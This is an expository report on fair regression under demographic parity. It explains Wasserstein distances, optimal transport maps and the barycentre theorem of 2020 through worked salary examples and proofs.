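# Optimal transport and barycentre methods for fair regression

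## Regression, protected groups and demographic parity

Fair regression, a field of machine learning and statistics, aims to predict a number, such as a salary, a grade or an insurance claim, without letting the prediction depend on membership of a protected group. A model that learns from historical records often predicts differently for men and women, or for people of different races, because their records differ. One remedy is to shift each group's predictions until all groups share a single distribution. Optimal transport, a field of mathematics that began with Gaspard Monge's work in 1781, studies how to make such a shift with the least total movement. Its central result for regression, from 2020, is that the best common distribution is a kind of average of the groups' own distributions, called a Wasserstein barycentre.

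### Predicting a salary

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) uses the salary of a job candidate as its example. Here $X$ is the candidate's skills, $S$ is the protected attribute, which divides candidates into two groups, and $Y$ is the salary that the market currently pays. Group $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of the population. A regression model is a function that takes the features and returns a number. The usual way to score it is squared error, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, averaged over the population.

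Suppose that half the candidates with a certain set of skills in a certain group earn 40, and the other half 50 (all figures in thousands of euros). A prediction of 45 misses everyone by 5, so its squared error is 25. A prediction of 48 misses half of them by 8 and half by 2, for an average of 34. The difference, 9, is the square of the distance from 48 to the group's average of 45. The same arithmetic works for any features. The most accurate prediction is therefore the average outcome among people who share those features,

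$$f^*(x,s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, S=s],$$

which statisticians call the regression function. Any other predictor $g$ adds to the error exactly its mean squared distance from $f^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f^*-g)^2].$$

The first term on the right is noise that no predictor using these features can remove. The most accurate predictor under an extra requirement, such as fairness, is therefore the permitted $g$ closest to $f^*$.

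Accuracy here is measured against what the market currently pays. If employers underpay one group, $f^*$ predicts the underpayment, and a predictor that left it out would have a larger squared error.

### Distribution, rank and quantile

To compare groups, we have to look at all their predictions together. For example, group 1 might have five people, with predicted salaries of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The distribution function $F_1(t)$ gives the share of the group whose prediction is at most $t$. So $F_1(40) = 0.6$, and $F_1(45)$ is also 0.6, because no prediction lies between 40 and 45. A person's within-group rank $u$ is the value of their group's distribution function at their own prediction, so the person with a predicted salary of 50 has rank 0.8.

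The quantile function $Q_1$ maps ranks back to predictions, so $Q_1(0.8) = 50$. For a rank that nobody holds exactly, it returns the smallest prediction whose rank is at least that high, so $Q_1(0.7)$ is also 50. In a large population whose predictions have a smooth distribution, the jumps between ranks disappear and the two functions are inverses. The ranks are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, whether well paid or badly paid. Someone at rank 0.8 in one group therefore has an obvious counterpart in every other group, and the transport methods rely on this throughout.

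### Demographic parity

A predictor $g$ satisfies demographic parity when its predictions have the same distribution in every protected group:

$$\mathbb{P}(g \le t \mid S=s) = \mathbb{P}(g \le t \mid S=s') \quad \text{for all } t, s, s'.$$

Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of group, so a candidate's predicted salary gives no information about the candidate's group. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) call this condition statistical parity in *Fair Regression*. They point out that if a decision maker later accepts or rejects candidates by applying one cut-off to all the predictions, acceptance rates will be equal across groups whatever the cut-off.

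Equal group averages do not guarantee this. If group 2 consists of five people with predicted salaries of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, both groups average 40. A landlord who requires a predicted salary of at least 50 accepts two of the five people in group 1 and nobody in group 2. With a cut-off of 35, the landlord accepts everyone in group 2 but only three people in group 1. Much of the early work on fair regression would have allowed these predictions. Agarwal and colleagues note that several earlier methods constrained only a few moments of the predictions, for example by requiring zero correlation with the protected attribute, which for two groups is equivalent to equal averages.

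Papers define "demographic parity" differently. Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, use the term for equal averages and call equality of whole distributions "strong demographic parity". Chzhen and colleagues use "demographic parity" for equality of whole distributions, as does the rest of this report.

Exact parity is rare in practice, so one needs a measure of how badly a predictor violates it. The commonest is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two distribution functions:

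$$\mathrm{KS}(1,2) = \sup_t |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|.$$

The distance between the two groups above is 0.4. The gap reaches that size at 35, where two-fifths of group 1 and none of group 2 lie below, and again at 45, where three-fifths of group 1 and all of group 2 do. The distance is the largest difference in acceptance rates that any single cut-off could produce, and it is zero exactly when parity holds. Published figures are not always comparable, because Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, measures the gap between two groups directly, while Agarwal and colleagues measure each group against the whole population. With two groups of equal size, the second figure is half the first, 0.2 instead of 0.4 here.

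The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance counts people and ignores money. If a model predicts 40,000 euros for everyone in one group and 40,001 for everyone in the other, the distance takes its maximum value of 1. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far the predictions lie apart. For predictions on a line, it compares people at the same rank:

$$W_2^2(1,2) = \int_0^1 \big(Q_1(u) - Q_2(u)\big)^2 \, du.$$

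In the one-euro case, $W_2$ is one euro. For the two groups of five, the differences at successive ranks are 18,000, 9,000, 0, 9,000 and 18,000 euros, so $W_2$ is their root mean square, about 12,700 euros. Perfect parity is the same under both measures, but the severity of a violation can differ widely.

One reason to want demographic parity is the belief that group differences in the records come from discrimination or faulty measurement. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) discusses this assumption under the label "we're all equal". The assumption is disputed. Under the rival assumption, "what you see is what you get", the records are already accurate and correcting them distorts them.

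### What the model may use, and where to correct it

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, divide the field by whether the model may use the protected attribute when it predicts. An aware predictor $g(x,s)$ takes the attribute $s$ along with the other features $x$, while an unaware predictor $g(x)$ takes only $x$. A model may have to be unaware because the law forbids direct use of the attribute or because nobody recorded it for the person at hand. Demographic parity is defined the same way in both settings, so even an unaware method needs some data that include $S$, if only to check the result.

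Leaving out the protected attribute does not by itself produce parity, because other features often carry much the same information, a problem that Zhao discusses as redundant encoding. Parity does hold when the features have the same distribution in both groups, since every predictor that uses only those features then has the same distribution of predictions in each group. In one of Zhao's examples, the features follow the same normal distribution in both groups, although the outcomes of otherwise identical people differ by exactly 2 units between groups. Features such as work history or place of residence seldom have the same distribution in both groups.

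The aware setting has its own drawback. To equalise two different distributions, the predictor has to apply a different rule to each group, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Two candidates with identical skills may then get different predicted salaries.

Methods also differ in the stage at which they make the correction. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) distinguishes changing the data before training, constraining the training itself, and changing the outputs afterwards. Correcting the data before training suits an organisation that cannot or will not alter its model, and the correction carries over to any model later trained on that data. It can also remove more than necessary, because it evens out features whether or not the predictions would have used them.

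The method of Agarwal and colleagues applies during training. They divide the range of predictions into a fine grid, which turns predicting a number into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the outcome exceeds each grid point. They then solve a sequence of weighted classification problems with standard software. This allows a tolerance for each group but requires repeated training.

Correction after training adjusts a model's predictions without changing the model. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys credit scores from an outside firm. The bank can transform the scores without seeing the training data or the model. Once a model exists, the method that Chzhen and colleagues developed needs no new outcomes, because a sample of people with known features and groups is enough to estimate the distribution functions and quantiles. Most transport methods for regression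 work after training and in the aware setting.

### How transport entered fairness research

The first uses of transport concerned employment law and yes-or-no decisions. US courts recognise disparate impact, under which a selection process can be unlawful because its results differ widely between groups, even if nobody intended the difference. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) looked for a way to alter a data set so that a classifier could not recover the protected attribute from it, and so could not produce a disparate impact.

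The repair proposed by Feldman and colleagues handles one feature at a time. It takes a person's within-group rank, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's own value with the median of those values. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 hold the same rank in their groups, so both receive 625. The repair preserves the order within each group. Feldman and colleagues also proved that the median distribution has the smallest total earth mover's distance to the groups' distributions. That distance, also called Wasserstein-1, is the average distance values must move.

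Treating features separately leaves a loophole. Two features can each have the same distribution in both groups and still be correlated in one group and not in the other, and a classifier that combines them can then tell the groups apart. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, a paper that later work cites as Gordaliza and colleagues (2019), moved the joint distribution of all the features to a Wasserstein barycentre instead. They also showed why this protects against every possible classifier. The lowest error with which any classifier can guess the group, averaged over the two groups, is

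$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - d_{TV}),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' distributions assign to the same event. When the repaired distributions coincide, $d_{TV}$ is zero and the best classifier does no better than a coin toss. A practical difficulty remained, in that a map computed from a sample covers only the people in that sample. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) adds a continuous approximation that extends the repair to people who arrive later.

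Meanwhile, others had begun to transport scores instead of features, including Zehlike and colleagues in a paper first circulated in 2017. An earlier proposal had mapped the disadvantaged group onto the privileged group's distribution. Zehlike and colleagues preferred the barycentre under $W_2$, which imposes no group's distribution on the others and is closest to all of them in the least-squares sense. They took the original score as given, so their optimality result concerns closeness to that score, not accuracy in predicting an outcome.

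Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, required the whole distribution of a classifier's scores between 0 and 1 to match across groups, because parity at one cut-off can fail at another. They aimed to do this while changing as few decisions as possible. If the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that a person's decision changes equals the distance their score moves. The expected share of changed decisions is therefore the average distance moved, which the Wasserstein-1 barycentre minimises.

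Chiappa and colleagues extended the approach to regression. They measured the change to each prediction by its square, which made the best common target the $W_2$ barycentre, with each group weighted by its share of the population. This still guaranteed only that the new predictions stayed as close as possible to those of the original model, so they could be inaccurate if that model was poor. When the original model is $f^*$, however, the squared distance from it is exactly the accuracy lost, by the decomposition of squared error given earlier. Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues independently made this connection between closeness and accuracy in 2020. They proved that, in the aware setting, the distribution of the most accurate predictor under demographic parity is the $W_2$ barycentre of the groups' $f^*$ distributions.

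## How transport maps give every group the same prediction distribution

The 2020 theorem relies on two facts about distributions on a line: the optimal way to transport one to another, and the form of an average of several under $W_2$. Both have short proofs, and together they give a formula that requires little more than sorted lists of predictions.

### Transport maps and couplings

In the earlier example, group 1 has predicted salaries of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and group 2 has 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 (in thousands of euros). A transport map from group 1 to group 2 changes each salary in group 1 so that together the new salaries are exactly those of group 2. In general, a function $T$ transports a distribution $\mu$ to a distribution $\nu$ if $T(Z)$ has distribution $\nu$ whenever the random variable $Z$ has distribution $\mu$.

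There are 120 such maps here, one for each way of matching the five values to group 2's five values. Under squared cost, the cost of a map is the average of $(Z-T(Z))^2$. The map that keeps the order, sending 20 to 38, 30 to 39 and so on, has cost 162. The map that reverses the order, sending 20 to 42 and 60 to 38, has cost 242. Both maps reproduce group 2's distribution exactly, so we choose between them by cost.

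A map has to send equal values to equal values. If everyone in a group has a prediction of 40, no map can spread them over 35 and 45. A coupling removes this restriction. It is a joint distribution for a pair $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ has distribution $\mu$ and $Z'$ has distribution $\nu$. It can be pictured as a table with a row for each old value and a column for each new one, where each cell holds the share of people who make that move. A row may have several non-zero cells, so half the people at 40 can go to 35 and the other half to 45. Every transport map $T$ gives a coupling, the joint distribution of $(Z,T(Z))$, but not every coupling comes from a map.

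The squared Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost that any coupling achieves:

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\min_{(Z,Z')}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(Z-Z')^2\big].$$

This definition works in any number of dimensions. In one dimension, it reduces to the rank-by-rank integral given earlier, because the optimal coupling pairs points of equal rank.

### Why the cheapest map matches equal ranks

Take two people with predictions $x<x'$ and two target values $y<y'$. Either the lower person gets the lower target, or the pairing crosses. Multiplying out the squares shows how much more the crossed pairing costs:

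$$(x-y')^2+(x'-y)^2-(x-y)^2-(x'-y')^2=2(x'-x)(y'-y)>0.$$

For people at 20 and 60 and targets of 38 and 42, the squared distances add up to 968 if the pairs cross and 648 if they don't. The difference of 320 is twice 40 times 4, which matches the formula. So whenever two pairs cross, swapping their targets reduces the total. After enough swaps no crossing remains, and the lowest value goes to the lowest target, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on. The order-preserving map therefore has the smallest total of the 120 maps.

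Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves this by the same exchange for every cost that is a strictly convex function of the displacement, which means roughly that each further unit of movement adds more to the cost than the last. *Fréchet Barycenters and a Law of Large Numbers for Measures* (2015) points out that the same map is optimal for all of these costs. With plain distance as the cost, matching ranks is still optimal, but other maps can tie with it. For example, the values 1 and 2 can be turned into 2 and 3 by moving both up by 1, or by moving only the 1 up by 2. The total distance is 2 either way, but the squared distances add up to 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so only the first is optimal under squared cost.

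For a distribution without ties, the rule becomes

$$T(z)=Q_\nu\big(F_\mu(z)\big).$$

The transport map takes a person's rank in the old distribution and returns the value at that rank in the new one. The new values have distribution $\nu$ because the ranks are evenly spread, and applying $Q_\nu$ to evenly spread ranks produces $\nu$. To show that the map is also optimal among all couplings, Peyré cuts the range of ranks into $N$ equal slices, applies the result for finite lists to the slices, and lets $N$ grow.

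The transport map between two normal distributions is a straight line. Suppose that group A makes up 60% of a population and its predicted salaries follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, or $N(50,10^2)$. Group B makes up the other 40%, and its predictions follow $N(40,5^2)$. A member of A with a predicted salary of 60 is one standard deviation above the group's mean, at rank 0.84. The person at the same rank in B is also one standard deviation above the mean, at 45. The map from A to B is therefore $T(z)=40+0.5(z-50)$. The squared distance $W_2^2$ between two normal distributions is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. Here it is $100+25=125$, so $W_2$ is about 11.2.

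### The barycentre averages quantiles

Turning A's predictions into B's would achieve demographic parity, but at the expense of moving only A. A compromise distribution can do better. Let $\nu_s$ be the distribution of the most accurate prediction $f^*(X,S)$ within group $s$, with distribution function $F_s$ and quantile function $Q_s$. The barycentre $\nu^*$ is the distribution $\nu$ that minimises

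$$\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu).$$

Agueh and Carlier introduced Wasserstein barycentres in 2011. In several dimensions computing one usually takes an iterative algorithm, but on a line it takes a few lines of algebra. Writing each distance as an integral over ranks and moving the sum inside gives

$$\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu)=\int_0^1\sum_s p_s\big(Q_s(u)-Q_\nu(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

At each rank $u$, we need the number $q$ with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the groups' values $Q_s(u)$. Put $Q^*(u)=\sum_s p_s Q_s(u)$ for their weighted average. Then

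$$\sum_s p_s\big(Q_s(u)-q\big)^2=\sum_s p_s\big(Q_s(u)-Q^*(u)\big)^2+\big(q-Q^*(u)\big)^2,$$

and the best choice is plainly $q=Q^*(u)$.

Choosing the best number separately at each rank still produces a valid quantile function. A quantile function must be non-decreasing, and $Q^*$ is, because it is a weighted average of the non-decreasing functions $Q_s$. *Characterization of barycenters in the Wasserstein space by averaging optimal transport maps* (2012) proves that the barycentre exists, is unique and has this form when the distributions being averaged are themselves random and lie on a bounded interval, with the weighted average replaced by an expectation.

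In the example, the prediction at rank $u$ is $50+10z$ in group A and $40+5z$ in group B, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that corresponds to that rank. The weighted average is

$$0.6\,(50+10z)+0.4\,(40+5z)=46+8z,$$

so the barycentre is $N(46,8^2)$.

Taking the barycentre differs from pooling the two groups' predictions. The pooled predictions also have a mean of 46, but their standard deviation is about 9.7 because the distance between the groups' means adds to the spread. If the groups had narrow distributions that were far apart, the pooled distribution would have two humps, while the barycentre would have a single narrow hump between them.

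Because equal-rank maps preserve each person's rank, moving someone from A's distribution to the barycentre and then to B's gives the same result as moving them directly from A to B. But Peyré shows that in two or more dimensions, composing two optimal maps generally does not give an optimal map.

### The theorem of 2020

Searching for the best fair predictor directly is awkward because the average of two fair predictors can be unfair. Suppose one predictor gives everybody their within-group rank $u$, while another gives members of A their rank $u$ and members of B the value $1-u$. Both spread predictions evenly between 0 and 1 in each group, so both satisfy parity. Their average gives members of A their rank but gives everyone in B one half. The set of fair predictors is therefore non-convex. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names this as a reason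 why methods that impose the parity constraint during training often need approximations or special algorithms.

The theorem avoids the difficulty by replacing the search over predictors with a search over distributions. An atom of a distribution is a single value that a positive share of the group receives. If no $\nu_s$ has an atom and each has a finite variance, then

$$\min_{g\ \text{fair}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(X,S)-g(X,S))^2\big]=\min_\nu\ \sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu),$$

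and the predictor that attains the minimum on the left is

$$g^*(x,s)=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f^*(x,s))\big).$$

Chzhen et al. and Le Gouic et al. both assumed that each $\nu_s$ has a density, which is slightly stronger than having no atoms. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) state the result under the weaker no-atoms condition in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*. The left-hand side is the extra squared error of the best fair predictor compared with $f^*$.

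The proof first shows that no fair predictor can go below the right-hand side, and then that $g^*$ reaches it. Start with any fair predictor $g$. Its predictions have the same distribution in every group, which we can call $\nu$. Now pick a random person from group $s$ and write down the pair $(f^*(X,s),\,g(X,s))$. The first number has distribution $\nu_s$ and the second has distribution $\nu$, so the pair is a coupling of the two. It costs at least as much as the cheapest coupling:

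$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(X,S)-g(X,S))^2\mid S=s\big]\ \ge\ W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu).$$

The average over the groups with weights $p_s$ is at least $\sum_s p_s W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu)$, and the barycentre minimises that sum. The argument puts no other condition on $g$, so the bound holds even if $g$ is randomised or uses the features in ways unrelated to $f^*$. This step also works whether or not the distributions have atoms.

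The other direction uses the equal-rank map from group $s$ to the barycentre $\nu^*$, which is $T_s(z)=Q^*(F_s(z))$. Applying it to the original prediction gives $g^*(x,s)=T_s(f^*(x,s))$, which is the formula above once we write $Q^*$ as a weighted average. Because $\nu_s$ has no atoms, $T_s$ maps it exactly to $\nu^*$, so the predictions of $g^*$ have distribution $\nu^*$ in every group and $g^*$ is fair. $T_s$ also minimises the average squared change among all maps from $\nu_s$ to $\nu^*$, so the average squared change within group $s$ equals $W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu^*)$. The weighted sum of these changes is the lower bound from the first half, which completes the proof. This half needs a different map for each group, so it works only in the aware setting.

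By the same argument, the best fair predictor $g^*$ is unique up to a set of people with probability zero. Any fair predictor that did equally well would need the barycentre as its common distribution and the optimal coupling within each group, and both are unique on a line with squared distance. The best fair predictor therefore uses a person's features only through $f^*$, so two people in the same group with the same original prediction get the same fair prediction even if their skills differ.

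Le Gouic and colleagues prove the lower bound for any restricted set of predictors, with each group's own prediction distribution in place of the common $\nu$. When the $\nu_s$ have densities, the bound is exact for every restriction that depends only on the groups' prediction distributions, such as a limit on how much the group averages may vary.

### What the formula does to a prediction

To compute the fair prediction $g^*$ for a person, we find the rank of their original prediction within their group. We then look up the original prediction at that rank in every group, including their own, and average these predictions, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

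Chzhen and colleagues spell this out for salaries. Take a candidate $x$ in group 1 and find a candidate $\bar x$ in group 2 who has the same rank by market salary. Both then receive

$$p_1 f^*(x,1)+p_2 f^*(\bar x,2).$$

One term of this average is the candidate's own market salary, and the other is the counterpart's.

In the running example, the member of A at 60 and the member of B at 45 both have rank 0.84 within their own groups, so both receive $0.6\times 60+0.4\times 45=54$. The correction is linear in each group, mapping $f^*$ to $46+0.8\,(f^*-50)$ for members of A and to $46+1.6\,(f^*-40)$ for members of B.

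| Within-group rank | Original prediction in A | Original prediction in B | Fair prediction in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.16 | 40 | 35 | 38 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 40 | 46 |
| 0.84 | 60 | 45 | 54 |
| 0.98 | 70 | 50 | 62 |

The correction changes the distances between people as well as the averages. Two members of A whose predictions differ by 10 end up 8 apart, while two members of B who differ by 10 end up 16 apart. Although B has the lower average, the correction also lowers the predictions of its lowest-ranked members. At a rank of about 0.02 both groups have a prediction of 30, and below that rank A's predictions are lower than B's because A is more spread out. A member of B at 27.5 has a counterpart in A at 25, and both receive 26.

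Within a group, the correction never reverses the order of two predictions. If $f^*(x,s)\ge f^*(x',s)$, then $x$ has at least as high a rank as $x'$, and since $Q^*$ is non-decreasing, $x$ also gets at least as high a fair prediction. Chzhen and Schreuder note that this property is called "rational ordering" in research on classification. It applies to the order of the predictions, which may differ from the order of the eventual outcomes, and it does not hold across groups. For example, a member of A with an original prediction of 52 moves to 47.6, while the member of B at 45 moves to 54, which reverses their order.

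Demographic parity alone does not require the barycentre. As Feng and colleagues observe, predicting $Q(F_s(f^*(x,s)))$ satisfies parity for any quantile function $Q$, because people at the same rank in their groups get the same prediction. The best $Q$ depends on the loss function. Under squared error, its value at each rank is the weighted average of the groups' values at that rank. Some other losses have no such closed formula.

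The weights also follow from the way one measures error. Averaging squared error over the whole population counts each group in proportion to its size. Chzhen and Schreuder allow other weights, which amounts to counting errors in some groups more heavily than their size would warrant. They compare three natural choices for a majority and a much smaller minority:

- Weights in proportion to group size leave the majority almost where it was and move the minority towards it.
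- Weights in inverse proportion to group size do the opposite.
- Equal weights move both groups to a point in between.

The choice of weights still matters in the running example, which is less lopsided. The pair who receive 54 under proportional weights would receive 52.5 under equal weights, where the common distribution is $N(45,7.5^2)$, and 51 under inverse weights, where it is $N(44,7^2)$. All three predictors satisfy parity exactly, but only the one with proportional weights has the lowest squared error for this population. Chzhen and Schreuder let the choice depend on the application and its social context.

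### Atoms and random tie-breaking

Atoms are common in practice. A decision tree, for instance, gives everyone in the same leaf the same prediction. The formula for $g^*$ can then fail to produce parity, because the ranks in a group with an atom are not evenly spread.

Suppose two groups are equally large. Everyone in group 1 has a prediction of 40, while half of group 2 has 30 and the other half 50. Averaging the quantile functions gives a barycentre with half the people at 35 and half at 45. But $F_1(40)=1$, so the formula gives everyone in group 1 the top rank and a new prediction of $0.5\times 40+0.5\times 50=45$. In group 2, half the people get 35 and the rest get 45. All of group 1 but only half of group 2 would therefore be above a cut-off of 40.

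Le Gouic and colleagues fix this with a lottery, which they derive from another form of the barycentre problem. In this form, one forms teams with one prediction from each group, so that the members drawn from each group have that group's distribution. A team's spread is the weighted sum of its members' squared distances from the team's weighted average. Minimising the average spread over all ways of forming teams is equivalent to finding the barycentre, and teaming people of the same rank again achieves the minimum. To do this, one draws a rank $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and puts $Q_1(U),\dots,Q_K(U)$ on the same team, where $K$ is the number of groups. Everyone on the team receives its weighted average.

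A person whose prediction is an atom can belong to several teams, so we draw one of them at random. In the example, a member of group 1 is teamed with someone at 30 or someone at 50 with equal probability, and so receives 35 or 45. In terms of ranks, each person at an atom gets a random rank between the share of the group strictly below that value and the share at or below it. The theorem then also holds for distributions with atoms, provided we allow random predictors.

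The lottery can greatly improve accuracy. In the example, it moves every prediction by 5, so the average squared change is 25. Without the lottery, a method using only the original predictions would have to give everyone in group 1 the same value, and parity would then require that value for everyone in group 2. The best single value is 40, which gives an average squared change of 50. However, the lottery can give two people with identical records predicted salaries 10,000 euros apart. Any feature that varies among the tied people and splits them in the right proportions could replace the lottery at the same squared error. Even a feature unrelated to salary would work, but using one would be hardly any easier to justify to the person who gets 35.

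Chzhen and colleagues break ties more simply, by adding a tiny random number to each prediction before ranking it, for instance one between $-0.00001$ and $0.00001$. This puts people with tied predictions in a random order and has practically no effect on predictions that were clearly different.

### Projecting any model to its nearest fair predictor

Nobody knows $f^*$ exactly. What an organisation has is some estimate $f$, which may be good or bad. The proof of the theorem, however, never used the fact that $f^*$ is the most accurate predictor. It used only the distributions of its predictions. If we replace $f^*$ with $f$ throughout, the same argument identifies the fair predictor closest to $f$. Le Gouic and colleagues call it the projection of $f$ to fairness:

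$$\Pi f(x,s)=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,Q_{f|s'}\big(F_{f|s}(f(x,s))\big),$$

where $F_{f|s}$ and $Q_{f|s}$ are the distribution and quantile functions of $f$'s predictions in group $s$. If $f$ already satisfies parity, all the quantile functions are the same and the projection leaves it unchanged. If $f=f^*$, the projection is $g^*$.

If the distributions are known exactly and have no atoms, the projection satisfies parity however poor the model is, but its accuracy still depends on the model. Suppose that a model gets group A right but predicts $80-f^*$ for every member of B. B's predictions still follow $N(40,5^2)$, so the barycentre is still $N(46,8^2)$ and the projection satisfies parity exactly. But the model has reversed the ranking within B, and the projection preserves that reversed order. A member of B whose prediction should have been 45 gets 35, which the projection moves to 38, whereas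 the best fair predictor would have given this person 54.

The further the model $f$ is from $f^*$, the more accuracy its projection can lose. Let $d$ be the root-mean-square distance between $f$ and $f^*$. The projection is the fair predictor closest to $f$, so it is at least as close to $f$ as the best fair predictor $g^*$ is. By the triangle inequality, $g^*$ is at most $d$ further from $f$ than from $f^*$, and the projection is at most $d$ further from $f^*$ than from $f$. The projection is therefore at most $2d$ further from $f^*$ than $g^*$ is.

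## The balance conditions and what each one guarantees

The projection of a poor model satisfies demographic parity as exactly as the projection of $f^*$ does, so fairness and accuracy need separate tests. The two are easy to confuse because writers on prediction and insurance use "balance" for several different conditions. Of the conditions below, only parity balance is equivalent to demographic parity, and $f^*$ satisfies all the others even though it is unfair.

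### Parity balance

Suppose a model predicts people's salaries from the district they live in and is not allowed to use their group. Group 1 makes up 60% of the population and group 2 makes up 40%. The population lives in five districts, and salaries are again in thousands of euros.

| District | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Difference | Average salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 | 60 |
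| South | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 40 |
| East | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 45 |
| West | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 30 |
| Centre | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 32 |

The most accurate prediction for each district is its average salary. These predictions violate parity, since 30% of group 1 but only 10% of group 2 would get a prediction of 60.

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the distributions of the features in the two groups, here the second and third columns. Their difference $\mu_1-\mu_2$ is a signed measure, which assigns an amount to every set of feature values, as a probability does, but the amount can be negative. It assigns $+0.20$ to North, and zero to North and South together. For each prediction that a predictor $f$ makes, we add up the amounts of the districts that get that prediction. These totals give the difference between the two groups' distributions of predictions, so $f$ satisfies parity exactly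 when every total is zero.

Suppose the model predicts 50 for North and South, 40 for East and West, and 30 for Centre. The totals are $0.20-0.20$, $0.10-0.10$ and 0, all zero, so the predictions are fair. In both groups, 40% of people get 50, 30% get 40 and 30% get 30, so the predictions carry no information about group, even though the districts do.

Any signed measure splits into a positive and a negative part that occupy separate places, which mathematicians call its Jordan decomposition. Here the positive part $\mu^+$ puts 0.20 on North and 0.10 on East, while the negative part $\mu^-$ puts 0.20 on South and 0.10 on West. Both parts add up to 0.30, which is the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, proved that an unaware predictor $f$ satisfies parity if and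 only if it carries the two parts to the same distribution:

$$f_\sharp\mu^+=f_\sharp\mu^-.$$

Here $f_\sharp\mu^+$ is the measure that assigns to each set of prediction values the $\mu^+$-mass that $f$ sends there. Divol and Gaucher restate this lemma and build their theory of unaware prediction on the same decomposition.

We prove this by splitting each group's feature distribution into a shared part and a remainder. In each district, the shared part is the smaller of the two groups' shares, which is 0.10 in each of the first four districts and 0.30 in Centre. Group 1's remainder is $\mu^+$ and group 2's is $\mu^-$. An unaware predictor treats the shared part identically in both groups, so the shared part cancels when we subtract group 2's distribution of predictions from group 1's, leaving $f_\sharp\mu^+-f_\sharp\mu^-$.

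The fair rules in the example follow from the lemma. Centre belongs entirely to the shared part, so any prediction there is compatible with parity. In the other four districts, an amount of 0.20 can only cancel another 0.20, so North must get the same prediction as South, and East the same as West. All four could also share one prediction, since that satisfies both equalities.

Chzhen and Schreuder point out that the argument fails if the predictor may use the protected attribute. The predictor could then give 35 to members of group 1 who live in Centre and 25 to members of group 2 who live there, and the shared part would no longer cancel. We can repair the argument by counting the attribute as a feature. No combination of features then occurs in both groups, so the shared part is empty, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the groups' entire distributions, and the lemma reduces to the definition of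 parity. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, treat the aware setting as a special case of the unaware one in this way. They call $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ the positive and negative variations of $\mu_1-\mu_2$.

The decomposition also gives a way to construct fair unaware predictors. Chzhen and Schreuder rank the people in $\mu^+$ by $f^*$ among themselves, do the same for $\mu^-$, and give everyone at rank $u$ in either part the prediction $Q(u)$. They leave $f^*$ unchanged where the two groups are equally common. If $f^*$ has no atoms on either part, the resulting predictor satisfies parity for every continuous non-decreasing function $Q$. Parity balance alone guarantees nothing about accuracy, since this includes a $Q$ that predicts salaries in the millions.

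### The same condition, person by person

Parity balance can also be written as a condition on an average over people. For someone with features $x$, define the signed group density

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\mathbb{P}(S=1\mid X=x)}{p_1}-\frac{\mathbb{P}(S=2\mid X=x)}{p_2}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the first term is the share of group 1 with features $x$ divided by the share of the whole population with those features, and the second term is the same ratio for group 2. North holds 22% of the population, so its density is $0.20/0.22$, or about 0.91. South holds 18%, so its density is about $-1.11$. Generali Lince and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "signed group probability", although it can lie outside the range from $-1$ to 1, as it does for South.

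Averaging $\Delta$ over the people whose features fall in some set recovers what $\mu_1-\mu_2$ assigns to that set. So for any set $A$ of prediction values,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in A\}\big]=\mathbb{P}(f(X)\in A\mid S=1)-\mathbb{P}(f(X)\in A\mid S=2),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in A\}$ equals 1 if the prediction lies in $A$ and 0 otherwise. Parity holds when the right-hand side is zero for every $A$. The left-hand side is zero for every $A$ exactly when $\Delta$ averages to zero among the people who share a prediction. Parity is therefore equivalent to

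$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X)\mid f(X)]=0.$$

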